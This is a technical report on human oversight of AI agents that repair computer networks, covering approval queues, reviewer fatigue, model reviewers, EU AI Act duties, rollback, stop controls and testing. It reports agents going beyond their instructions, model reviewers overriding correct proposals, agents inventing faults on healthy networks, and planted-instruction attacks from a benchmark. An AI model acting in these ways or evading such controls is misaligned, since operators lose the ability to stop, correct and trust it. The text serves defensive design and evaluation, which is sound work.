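Four of the five systems tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait for an answer with no time limit. On a network, a request should move along the chain described earlier. Each new person should get current readings, a list of who has already received the request, and the original deadline of 02:24. If each handoff extended the deadline, the gate's tests would keep getting older.

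When a request passes to another reviewer, earlier recipients can still answer it, and the first valid answer closes it. At a shift change, the outgoing reviewer should assign each open request to a named person. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds that stopping an agent must withdraw its open requests, so that an approval given at 02:20 can't start an action by an agent stopped at 02:15. It also describes a failure in which software shuts down, answers its own pending request with "cancel", and later treats that answer as a person's refusal, so the log needs a separate entry for requests that nobody decided.

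### How many requests one person can handle

If a review takes 12 minutes, one person working an 8-hour shift without breaks can do 40. An agent that makes 1,000 proposals a day can therefore escalate only 4 per cent of them to that person. Nine agents working around the clock at Smith and Pai's default limit of five changes an hour would together produce 1,080 a day. Three shifts, with one reviewer on each, would cover the full 24 hours and raise the maximum to 12 per cent.

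The practical limit is lower because requests don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 12 minutes, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = 12 × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the fraction of the shift that the reviewer spends reviewing. The last column adds the 12 minutes for the review itself.

| Requests per shift | Share of 1,000 proposals | Average minutes to a decision |
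|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18 |
| 26 | 2.6% | 23 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 36 |
| 38 | 3.8% | 126 |

The last figure is a long-run average, and a single shift might end before the queue became that long. For the card restart, escalating stopped being worthwhile after 23.5 minutes, so this reviewer can take about 26 such requests a shift. Real faults can cause longer waits than this model predicts, because one broken link can set off a dozen requests at once.

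### What happens to people's attention

The largest measurement in this area comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

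The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. A model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why people missed about 83 per cent near the start. The testers may have trusted the machine's suggestions too much, which is called automation bias. They may also have had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. The study wasn't designed to separate these two causes.

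Figures from real use are suggestive but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, while its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Those rates could be appropriate if nearly all the commands were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

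Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with plans, though they may reject many of them because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the model reviewer. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. Anthropic sells the product, and its article announces the model reviewer as the new default.

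### How far this applies to network engineers

A network engineer who makes 40 review decisions a day, each with a full bundle, and who answers for any outage is in a very different position from a developer who clicks through a prompt every minute. Those differences should help, so 13.6 per cent is probably too pessimistic for a well-run operations centre. Nispel, an executive at the network vendor Extreme Networks, argues in *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval becomes a ritual there too, as systems prove reliable and alerts multiply. Nispel gives no measurements to support this opinion.

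The coding result is still a reason not to assume that reviewers are reliable. If engineers missed harmful restarts as often as the testers missed dangerous commands, escalating the restart would cost about 4,140 dollars on average, compared with 3,000 for permitting it. An operator needs to know how often its own reviewers catch harmful actions before it relies on them.

### Fewer requests, planted tests and second reviewers

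The most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer and better requests. If one failing card causes alarms on forty ports, the software should combine them into one request. Kodathala and colleagues also cap the number of pending requests, limit how fast an agent can make them, and lock out an agent after repeated refusals. Of the seven agent tools they could measure, none limited a flood of requests within a run. Even with their limits, 45 to 60 per cent of floods obtained a wrongful approval from a simulated human approver, so limits alone won't protect an inattentive reviewer.

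A cap can also hide an urgent request during a large outage. When the queue is full, the gate should block further risky actions and alert the duty manager that it is blocking them.

Reviewers can also approve a whole plan at once instead of making several small decisions, and people seem to read a single plan more closely. This suits the drain, restart and restore sequence, provided that the gate has tested every step and the approval covers only those steps.

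Planted tests, like the one in Anthropic's study, let an operator measure reviewers' attention directly. The software occasionally inserts a proposal with a known flaw, such as a restart on a site's only working link, and makes sure it can never run. Two tests a shift would take 5 per cent of the reviewer's time and produce 20 results in ten shifts. If the team caught 16 of the 20, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent, so the operator would need to pool results over months. Some of the planted proposals should be sound, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything that looked like a test. Anthropic's study didn't test whether planted cases also make reviewers more attentive.

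Requiring two people to approve an action helps most when each is already careful. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of harmful actions independently, both miss only 4 per cent. If each misses 86 per cent, as the coding testers did, both still miss about 75 per cent. They may also miss the same action because they are reading the same wrong network map, or because the second trusts the first. The software can reduce the second reviewer's reliance on the first by hiding the first verdict until the second person has decided. Two reviews per request halve the number of requests a team can handle, so the method makes sense mainly for severe and irreversible actions.

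### A first pass by another model

A model doesn't tire the way people do, and in Anthropic's study its catch rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, the inattentive people would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have passed both.

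An operator also has to count the harmless actions a model stops. Anthropic tested the first version of its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents. A fast first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage examined only the flagged actions and cut the rate to 0.4 per cent. At 1,000 proposals a day, mostly harmless, the first stage alone would send about 85 needless requests to a person who can handle 40, while both stages together would send about four.

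The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, while the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be roughly 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A network gate can avoid many of these errors by checking the approval record for consent.

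Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the data its tools returned. Adding those made the reviewer worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions, possibly because the agent's account influenced it.

A model reviewer can do new harm if it is allowed to replace an action as well as question it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave two small open models 96 correct proposals to review in a synthetic policy task. When free to override the proposals, each model changed 85 of the 96 into worse choices. Ali then accepted a change only if the reviewer identified a rule violation that software could confirm and offered a repair that obeyed the rules, and all 96 correct proposals were kept.

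Giving the reviewer a "keep" option alone worked for one model but failed for the other, which replaced all 48 correct proposals in that test. The evidence requirement also prevented reviewers from improving proposals that were legal but mediocre. In a second task, this reduced the share of optimal choices by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

The model reviewer could be allowed to escalate an action that the gate would otherwise permit, but not to substitute another action or approve one that needs human approval. This would lose some improvements, but for a network that is better than letting a second model rewrite sound repairs. Anthropic says its own reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

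### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks and degree of autonomy. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A one-line prompt with an "approve" button would probably not meet these requirements, and a second model can't replace the human overseer, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification.

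Whether a network agent is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that definition in July. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

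The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which came out before the new definition and aren't binding, interpret the category as covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists the Commission's examples. The category excludes network optimisation, load prediction and trouble-ticket management, but includes fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre. The operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive.

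On that reading, most agents that reroute traffic or restart cards aren't high-risk. It's less clear whether an agent is high-risk if its mistake could stop emergency calls across a region, as the Rogers outage did. The new wording about failures that endanger health could cover such an agent, but the draft guidelines' focus on physical integrity suggests otherwise. Its operator needs legal advice, and would be prudent to meet Article 14 either way.

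The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Restricting an agent to recommendations may not change its class either. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but the European Commission says in its draft that a system producing a specific recommendation plays a decisive role and can't use that exemption.

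The duties for this category now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. McCann FitzGerald notes that a system already in use by then stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant design change. The category may also grow. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is monitoring proposals to include systems integral to an infrastructure's reliability and continuity, which would describe many network management agents.

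## Checking the result and stopping the agent

The gate and the reviewer judge a change by its predicted effects, and some harmful changes will get past both. Software therefore has to measure what happened after an action runs and undo the change if the result is bad. A person also has to be able to stop an agent that keeps making mistakes.

### Measuring the effect of a change

At Eastfield, the gate permitted a change that moved 3.5 gigabits per second of traffic from link A, which was corrupting packets, to link B. Before the command runs, software should record the expected readings and the readings that would make it reverse the change. The record might look like this, with invented loss figures:

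| Measurement | Before | Expected after | Reverse the change if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on link A | 3.5 Gb/s | Near zero | Still above 0.5 after two minutes |
| Traffic on link B | 4.5 Gb/s | About 8 Gb/s | Above 9 |
| Customers' packet loss | 0.4% | Near zero | Above 0.4% |
| Management access to both routers | Working | Working | Either router stops answering |

Smith and Pai require the software to collect new telemetry after every change and run its fault detection again, without using cached or estimated values. The reading has to be taken after the change, so the 60-second age limit in the region's bounds isn't strict enough for this check. A reading taken 20 seconds before the change would meet that limit and show link B at a comfortable 4.5. Five-minute averages have a similar flaw, because for the first few minutes they mostly describe the network before the change.

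Alarm settings can also hide a failed repair. By default, the software described in the draft waits 300 seconds before raising the same alarm again. If that delay applied to the check after a change, a persistent fault would produce no new alarm for up to 300 seconds and the repair would look successful. Smith and Pai therefore require the check to bypass the delay.

The draft's check tests whether the resource that the agent changed has improved, which suits a port reset better than a drained link. Moving traffic off link A doesn't repair A, so the detector may still report the same fault. Read literally, the draft would then have the software move customers' traffic back onto the corrupting link. Any new problem would probably be on link B, which the draft doesn't require the check to cover. Developers can avoid both errors by writing a success test into each action's registry entry, as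 the table does for a cost change.

### Deciding when to roll back

If the target's condition has worsened or failed to improve, Smith and Pai's software restores the saved state and escalates to a person. One passage of the draft applies this rule to worsening of any severity, while another sets the trigger at warning level. Either way, the software acts before an alarm becomes critical, because waiting would let avoidable damage build up.

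A rule this strict will reverse some good repairs. In the earlier STRATUS example, emptying a faulty machine made the severity score worse before it improved, so a check at the wrong moment would have undone a repair that was working. If software watches ten independent readings, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false warning, it will also roll back about 18 per cent of harmless changes, and each rollback moves customers' traffic again. An operator could reverse a change at once if it cuts off a site or management access, but require smaller problems to persist for several readings before reversing it.

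After escalating, the agent must not retry the same repair unless a person allows it or the fault clears and returns. The second exception is too loose for intermittent faults. Each time the errors stop by themselves for ten minutes and come back, the agent may repeat a repair that has just made things worse, up to the link's daily limit. An operator could require a person's permission to retry a repair after any rollback.

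The draft also contradicts itself about rollbacks. It defines a remediation action as any modification the agent makes in response to an anomaly, which seems to include a rollback, and it forbids these actions while routing reconverges. A bad routing change can cause reconvergence, so the agent would have to both reverse the change and leave it in place. The operator should exempt rollbacks explicitly. A confirmed commit, in which the device automatically reverses a change that isn't confirmed before a timer expires, provides a second safeguard.

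### Starting with a small part of the network

The operator can try a change on a few devices before applying it to many. Suppose the operator adds a registry entry that raises the maximum packet size at both ends of a link, and wants the new size on all 20 links in the region. The agent could change one link, then four more, then the other fifteen, with a check before each step. The limit of five changes an hour would spread the work over at least three hours anyway.

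The links changed first have to resemble the rest. If nine of the region's 12 routers come from one manufacturer and three from another, a trial on a link between two of the nine doesn't show whether the change works on the other three. A small trial can also miss an occasional fault. If the change fails on one link in ten, a trial on one link will miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, and a trial on five will miss it about 59 per cent of the time. Comparing the changed links with similar unchanged ones helps separate the effect of the change from, say, an evening rise in traffic.

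Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why the company, which carries traffic for many websites, adopted staged rollout for configuration changes. The company already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but configuration changes reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. Two such changes caused outages in late 2025. The first lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

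Each Cloudflare team that releases software this way must define in advance which measurements indicate success, how the rollout will proceed and what to do if it fails. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that applies the same method to configuration, with automatic rollback. Most of its internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

### How a short wait passes a bad change

A staged rollout protects customers only if a fault has time to appear before the next stage begins. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes such a failure in a Microsoft service that directs traffic to customers' applications through more than 200 sites. On 29 October 2025, a sequence of valid customer changes produced data that could crash the software at those sites. According to Microsoft's review, which Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces,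 the software crashed about five minutes after loading the data, but the rollout system waited only about a minute between stages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The change enters the system |
| 15:36 | A pre-production stage loads it, and health checks pass |
| 15:39 | Most sites have the change, and health checks still pass |
| 15:41 | The first crashes begin, in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks further configuration changes |
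| 15:45 | Crashes have spread to sites worldwide |

A six-minute wait at the first stage would have revealed the crash before the change reached customers. Because every check had passed before the crash appeared, the system also saved the bad configuration as "last known good", the copy it would use for rollback. Engineers had to edit that copy by hand, and the service didn't fully recover until 00:05. An operator should keep several earlier versions and mark a new one as good only after the full observation period.

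Longer waits slow every change, including urgent ones. A worldwide rollout used to take 5 to 10 minutes. Tiwari and colleagues report that after the outage it took about 45 minutes, and Microsoft now tells customers to expect up to 20 minutes. Its engineers also shortened the delay before a fault appears by making the software finish processing a configuration before it reports success. A fault of this type should now appear within ten seconds.

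Some delays between a network change and its effect are hard to shorten. If an agent moves traffic at 02:00, the new path may not fill up until the next evening. Smith and Pai don't say how long to observe a change, so developers must choose a period for each action. After a change to a link's routing metric, software might confirm the commit after ten minutes of good readings and check the link again at the next traffic peak.

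A long observation period won't help if the health check measures the wrong thing. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 30 September 2026 involving gateways that connect customers' networks to its cloud. Each gateway has redundant instances, and the update was supposed to restart one while another carried the traffic. But the system marked restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their routes, then updated the others. Some customers lost both instances, and their connections returned only when the gateways timed out after about 30 minutes and loaded a saved configuration. A test that sent traffic through the first instance would probably have caught the problem.

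### Ways to stop an agent

Rollback reverses one bad change, but an agent that has wrong information about the network may keep proposing others, so a person needs to interrupt it. The first three methods in this table come from INT-1, Ma and colleagues' requirement for interrupting an agent. The fourth comes from their requirement for adjustable bounds.

| Method | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
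| Pause | The agent stops but keeps its task, plan and data | The data go out of date |
| Hard stop without rollback | The run ends and the network stays as it is | Half-finished work remains in place |
| Hard stop with rollback | The run ends and software reverses the agent's changes | The rollback may remove useful changes |
| Withdrawal of write access | The agent can read and diagnose but not change anything | Half-finished work remains in place |

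Suppose the agent has moved traffic off Eastfield's link A and turned off that link's port when an engineer sees link B filling up. A pause would leave the site on one overloaded link. A hard stop with rollback would turn the port back on and then restore the old routing cost. If link B had plenty of room and the engineer only doubted the diagnosis, a pause would be better. The engineer could then correct the agent's data, add a constraint or edit the next step. Ma and colleagues require that a supervisor be able to do all three.

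Stopping an agent can change the network even when the engineer wants to leave it as it is. If the agent sent a change using a confirmed commit, killing the process that holds the session normally makes the device reverse the change if it is still unconfirmed. The stop control should therefore show which changes are unconfirmed.

Ma and colleagues also require that a stop work regardless of the model's reasoning and even if the model doesn't respond. A stop message sent to the model fails if the model is stuck in a loop, never processes the message or misinterprets it. The enforcement point can block changes whatever the model does, because it holds the credentials and can refuse all of the agent's commands.

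Smith and Pai similarly forbid the agent from delaying a stop or asking for confirmation. They suggest ordinary process signals for the emergency stop, but a hung program may not act on the usual termination signal. Stopping the program also doesn't recall commands a router has already received. The operator therefore needs to block new commands first and then check what is still running. Since a stopped agent can't check or reverse its own work, separate software should hold the snapshots and handle the checking and reversal.

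Few of these options exist in a standard form. Wu finds that operators mostly reuse blunt methods, such as killing a process or revoking its keys, which don't save the agent's state or let anyone stop just one kind of action. Some agent frameworks can pause and resume an agent, but outside software has no standard way to trigger this.

Resuming work after a pause is also risky. The Microsoft incident of September 2026 began when a temporary restriction on updates expired and many gateways resumed updating within a short period. The surge of restarts and requests overwhelmed a control service that an earlier change had slowed. An operator with 200 paused agents should restart a few at a time and send every pending proposal back through the gate.

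### When part of the agent fails

Smith and Pai recommend five degradation levels, which reduce what the agent may do as its components fail.

| Level | Condition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything works | Monitor, diagnose and make changes within its bounds |
| 1 | It can't reach the AI model | Monitor, detect faults and send alerts |
| 2 | It can't send notifications | Monitor, detect faults and keep logs |
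| 3 | It can't write to its permanent log | Keep a local log only |
| 4 | It can't collect telemetry | Shut down safely |

The agent may make changes only at Level 0. Smith and Pai argue that the agent can't reason about a fault without the model, that nobody learns what it did without notifications, and that nobody can investigate afterwards without a log. But if the connection to the model fails just after a change, this rule, read literally, would also forbid the rollback. Restoring a saved configuration doesn't need a model, so the operator should allow rollback at Levels 1 and 2 as well.

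A separate rule in the draft limits the agent to monitoring when it can't reach a person through any channel. The draft counts a system log as a channel, so an agent could avoid this limit by writing to a log that nobody reads at night. Requiring an engineer to acknowledge a regular test message would be stricter.

At Level 2 the agent also can't report that its notifications have failed. Other software has to detect when the agent stops sending messages, which is easier if it sends regular status reports. The first version of Ma and colleagues' requirements provides for such reports.

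### The Facebook outage of October 2021

All these controls assume that people and software can still reach the equipment. On 4 October 2021, a fault in ordinary maintenance tools took down Facebook's network and cut off that access (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's backbone joined its data centres through tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all its connections, cutting the data centres off from each other and from the internet. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such mistakes, but a bug prevented it from blocking the command.

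An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Smaller Facebook sites ran the DNS servers that gave the rest of the internet the addresses of its services. If one of these servers couldn't reach the data centres, it treated its own connection as unhealthy and withdrew the BGP routes leading to it. That makes sense when one site has a fault, since traffic can go to another. This time every site lost its connection to the backbone and withdrew its routes, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

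Engineers couldn't access the data centres remotely in the usual way because the networks were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had an out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment, but that was down too. The company didn't explain why in its account.

The company sent engineers to the data centres. Strict security slowed their entry, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after they got in.

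Facebook then had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems or caused new crashes. The company had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, but it had practised large restarts in "storm" drills, and it restored its services without another widespread failure. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage*.

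Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* quotes security specialists who blamed the design more than the bug. One of them, Fred Cohen, said that "no single act should have this level of consequence". The criticism also applies to a gate for AI agents, because the gate will have bugs too. A staged command might have disconnected only one part of the backbone. A rollback timer on the routers might have restored the links without anyone having to reach the routers, though Facebook doesn't say enough about the command to be sure.

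### A separate path for stopping and repair

Rogers and Facebook had to send people to their sites because the failure of the main network also cut off remote management. An operator needs a path to its agents and routers that doesn't depend on the network those agents manage. This backup path needs its own connection, perhaps from another company. Engineers also need logins, a stored list of router addresses and copies of the essential tools, including the stop control, that all work without the main network.

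Cloudflare had a similar problem in its 2025 outages, when its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. It has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. An operator can run a smaller drill by disconnecting a test site from the main network, then trying to stop its agent and restore a router over the backup path.

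A stop command may still fail to arrive, so it helps if the agent's permission to make changes expires by itself. Wu describes short-lived credentials as current best practice. If write access lasts five minutes and only the operator's control system can renew it, an agent that loses contact with that system will be limited to monitoring within five minutes. Automatic repairs in the agent's part of the network then stop until contact returns, but rollback timers on the devices keep running.

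A backup path also gives attackers another way in. Facebook accepted slower recovery in exchange for stronger everyday security, and an operator makes the same trade-off when deciding who may use the path. The agent should have no credentials for the backup path, because an agent that could change the path could cut off the people trying to stop it.

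## Testing the bounds and changing the agent's authority

An operator that has built a gate, trained its reviewers and set up a stop control still doesn't know how well they work together, or how often the agent will propose something harmful. The operator can find out by testing in stages, each of which exposes a little more of the real network to the agent. The results help it decide which actions the agent may take alone and when to withdraw that permission.

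### From replay to limited autonomy

Suppose the operator of the region with 12 routers and 20 links wants an agent to change link costs without asking. The operator could test the agent in this order.

| Stage | What happens | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Software feeds the agent the alarms, telemetry and tickets from past faults | What a different repair would have done |
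| Simulation | The agent repairs faults that engineers inject into an emulated network | Hardware faults and real customers' traffic |
| Shadow running | The agent makes proposals about the live network without write access, while staff do the repairs | Whether its proposals would have worked |
| Approval of every action | The agent makes real changes after a reviewer agrees to each one | How it performs when nobody checks first |
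| Limited autonomy | The agent makes one type of change in one region alone | How it would handle other actions or places |

Replaying past incidents takes little effort, but it can overstate the agent's ability. Bilal and colleagues warn that incident records contain many near-duplicates, so an agent tuned on one fault may be tested on almost the same fault. They recommend splitting the records by date and checking for overlap. The operator also has to remove anything that staff wrote after the repair, since a closing note such as "replaced faulty optics" reveals the answer. If the agent requests a reading that nobody took at the time, replay cannot supply it.

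Simulation is the first stage that can test recovery. Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent that makes the right change but can't detect a bad trial or prepare a rollback hasn't demonstrated safe autonomy. The test therefore has to include changes that go wrong, a defined trigger for undoing them and a time limit for recovery.

Smith and Pai start any new installation with shadow running. Their software arrives with repairs switched off and a dry-run mode switched on, and an operator has to change both settings before the agent can act on the network. During this stage, staff should choose their own repair before they see the agent's proposal. Otherwise, they may agree with the proposal only because they followed it.

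### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what an operator needs to know, but each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | Definition | A bad way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions permitted | Share of harmful proposals that the gate lets through | Block everything |
| Good actions blocked | Share of sound proposals that the gate refuses | Permit everything |
| Escalation rate | Share of proposals that go to a reviewer | Permit the doubtful cases |
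| Reviewer overrides | Share of escalated proposals that reviewers reject or modify | Overload reviewers until they approve everything |
| Rollbacks | Share of harmful changes, and separately of harmless ones, that software reverses | Loosen the test that triggers a rollback |
| Time to repair | Time from the start of the fault until fresh readings confirm that service is back | Leave the hard faults to people |

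A gate's reported miss rate depends on the denominator. If an agent makes 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, and the gate permits 5 of the harmful ones, it has missed 5 per cent of the harmful proposals. Dividing by all proposals instead gives 0.05 per cent, which reflects how rarely the agent proposes harm more than how well the gate works.

Rollback tests need separate rates for harmful and harmless changes. In an invented example from Bilal and colleagues, engineers run 40 trial changes, 20 harmful and 20 harmless. Software reverses 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the harmless ones. The overall rollback rate is 50 per cent, the same as coin tosses would produce on average. The separate rates, 90 per cent for harmful changes and 10 per cent for harmless ones, show that the software can distinguish between them.

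### Choosing an agent on one score

Tests of configuration repair show clearly that two measures of performance can diverge. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken configurations for networks of 20 to 754 devices. Software then worked out where traffic would go after each repair and checked it against the intended behaviour. The fix score is the number of problems solved, and the regression rate is the number of new problems introduced, each divided by the total of original and new problems.

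| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Cases fully repaired with nothing new broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |

An operator who looked only at fix scores would choose GPT-5.2, which caused more than twice as much new breakage as the other model for almost the same number of complete repairs. Newer models have replaced both, so the low success rates are out of date, but operators still need to check new breakage as well as fix scores.

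Safety measures can also make an agent less useful. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let agents check their work with a verification tool during the task. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the regression rate from 4.4 to 1.3 per cent but also lowered the fix score from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent. They suggest that the extra checking made the model more cautious. That looks like a good trade for a live network, but an operator who tracked only the fix score would have removed the tool.

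Averages can hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. In the NetInjectBench tests of planted instructions, a static allow list let through unsafe actions in only 5 per cent of attacks. When Shayoni and colleagues broke the results down by type of harm, all 12 unsafe actions came from attacks that sought internal network maps. The list stopped none of these attacks because it blocked only configuration changes.

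### Including networks with nothing wrong

Most tests of network agents start from a real fault. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) offers hundreds of incidents covering 54 kinds of problem, and reports that larger models detect problems more often but still struggle to locate them. Every scenario contains a fault, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would report one in a healthy network.

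*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) added scenarios in which the network is healthy but a user's ticket reports a fault. These made up 72 of the 200 scenarios, which were run with three agents in emulated networks. When a fault was real and the ticket described it accurately, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. They did about as well when the ticket attributed the fault to the wrong device. On healthy networks, the agents reported a fault in 11 to 24 per cent of the runs in which they gave an answer.

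The agents usually disproved the complaint, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to name as the cause. The agent with the highest rate, 24 per cent, used the same model as the agent with the lowest, but it also had playbooks for families of faults. The playbooks may have given it more possible causes to check.

The wording of the ticket mattered a great deal. When Tseng and colleagues rewrote the tickets to sound unsure and took out the addresses and device names, the agent that had done best on the standard tickets reported a fault in 74 per cent of its answers. In about half of the runs, it ran out of turns without answering.

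Suppose an operator receives 1,000 tickets a month, of which 200 report faults that don't exist. At an error rate of 11 per cent, the agent would diagnose faults in 22 healthy systems, and it could do so in many more if the tickets are vague. Requiring an independent alarm or reading before a restart would prevent some of the resulting repairs. Along with the badly written tickets, the operator's replay set should include false alarms in roughly the proportion that its own staff see.

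### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made n changes and none has done harm. If each change has the same chance p of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of a record this clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

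p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent makes n changes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean changes, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 clean changes. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the requirement to about 47,000 changes.

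At the region's limit of five changes an hour, 30,000 changes would take at least 250 days, and at a more realistic three a day, 27 years. Emulation is faster. Tseng and colleagues' runs took about six minutes each, one at a time on an ordinary workstation. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take around four months, or less than a week on 20 machines. It is harder to find 30,000 faults that differ in ways that matter.

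NetInjectBench gives a real record to try this on. The gate that checks trusted approval records permitted no unsafe action in 240 attacks, and 3 ÷ 240 is 1.25 per cent. Shayoni and colleagues report an upper bound of 1.58 per cent, because they use a different method, the Wilson interval. With no failures, its upper end is:

z² ÷ (n + z²)

Here z is 1.96, the usual value for a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which gives 3.84 ÷ 243.84. Either way, the test can't rule out a failure rate of one in every 60 to 80 attacks, even if we treat each attack as an independent trial.

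### When many trials count as few

The 240 attacks consist of 80 scenarios, each run on three models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so they aren't independent. If the three results for a scenario always matched, there would effectively be only 80 trials, and the simple bound would rise to 3.75 per cent.

All 240 attacks on that gate tested much the same rule, so counting them isn't the best test of it. Shayoni and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment, in which they took ten approved changes and made nine faulty versions of each approval record, for instance with the wrong device, an expired maintenance window or no change number. The gate allowed all ten valid changes and blocked all 90 faulty versions. An operator can test each rule of its own gate in this way, which needs dozens of well-chosen cases rather than thousands of random ones.

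The agent is harder to test because nobody can list the rules it follows. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 configuration tasks in emulated networks, and the best agent completed 85.2 per cent. The tasks were built from 96 templates, each with five versions that differed in details such as addresses and interface names. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the tasks were independent, but about 7 if the five versions of each template always succeeded or failed together.

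A test also has to detect the failures that occur. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass all their tests and still leak routes or break connections elsewhere, because they test for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. An agent with no recorded failures may therefore have caused some that the tests didn't cover. On a live network, customers' complaints and later outages are therefore worth checking against the agent's changes.

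Even many independent trials prove little about conditions they didn't include. A thousand cost changes on quiet nights provide little evidence about a cost change during a storm, and no evidence about restarting a card. Rogers's risk rating ignored this limit. Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds one message that misleads the agent can send it every day.

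### Evidence thins as agents begin to act

Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence for safety weakens as agents receive more authority. Their survey, which covers work up to 28 August 2026, includes 13 language-model systems that carry out network or cloud operations tasks. Eight only read data and diagnose, and six of those have some evidence from production. Five can plan or make limited changes. One of those has evidence from a real operational case, and the other four ran in test environments.

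None of the 13 studies tested the whole sequence in which an agent proposes a change, an independent verifier checks it, software carries it out, and a rollback restores the network if the change fails. None had its rollback independently assessed. Bilal and colleagues call this the capability–assurance gap, and they caution that 13 systems are too few to describe the whole field.

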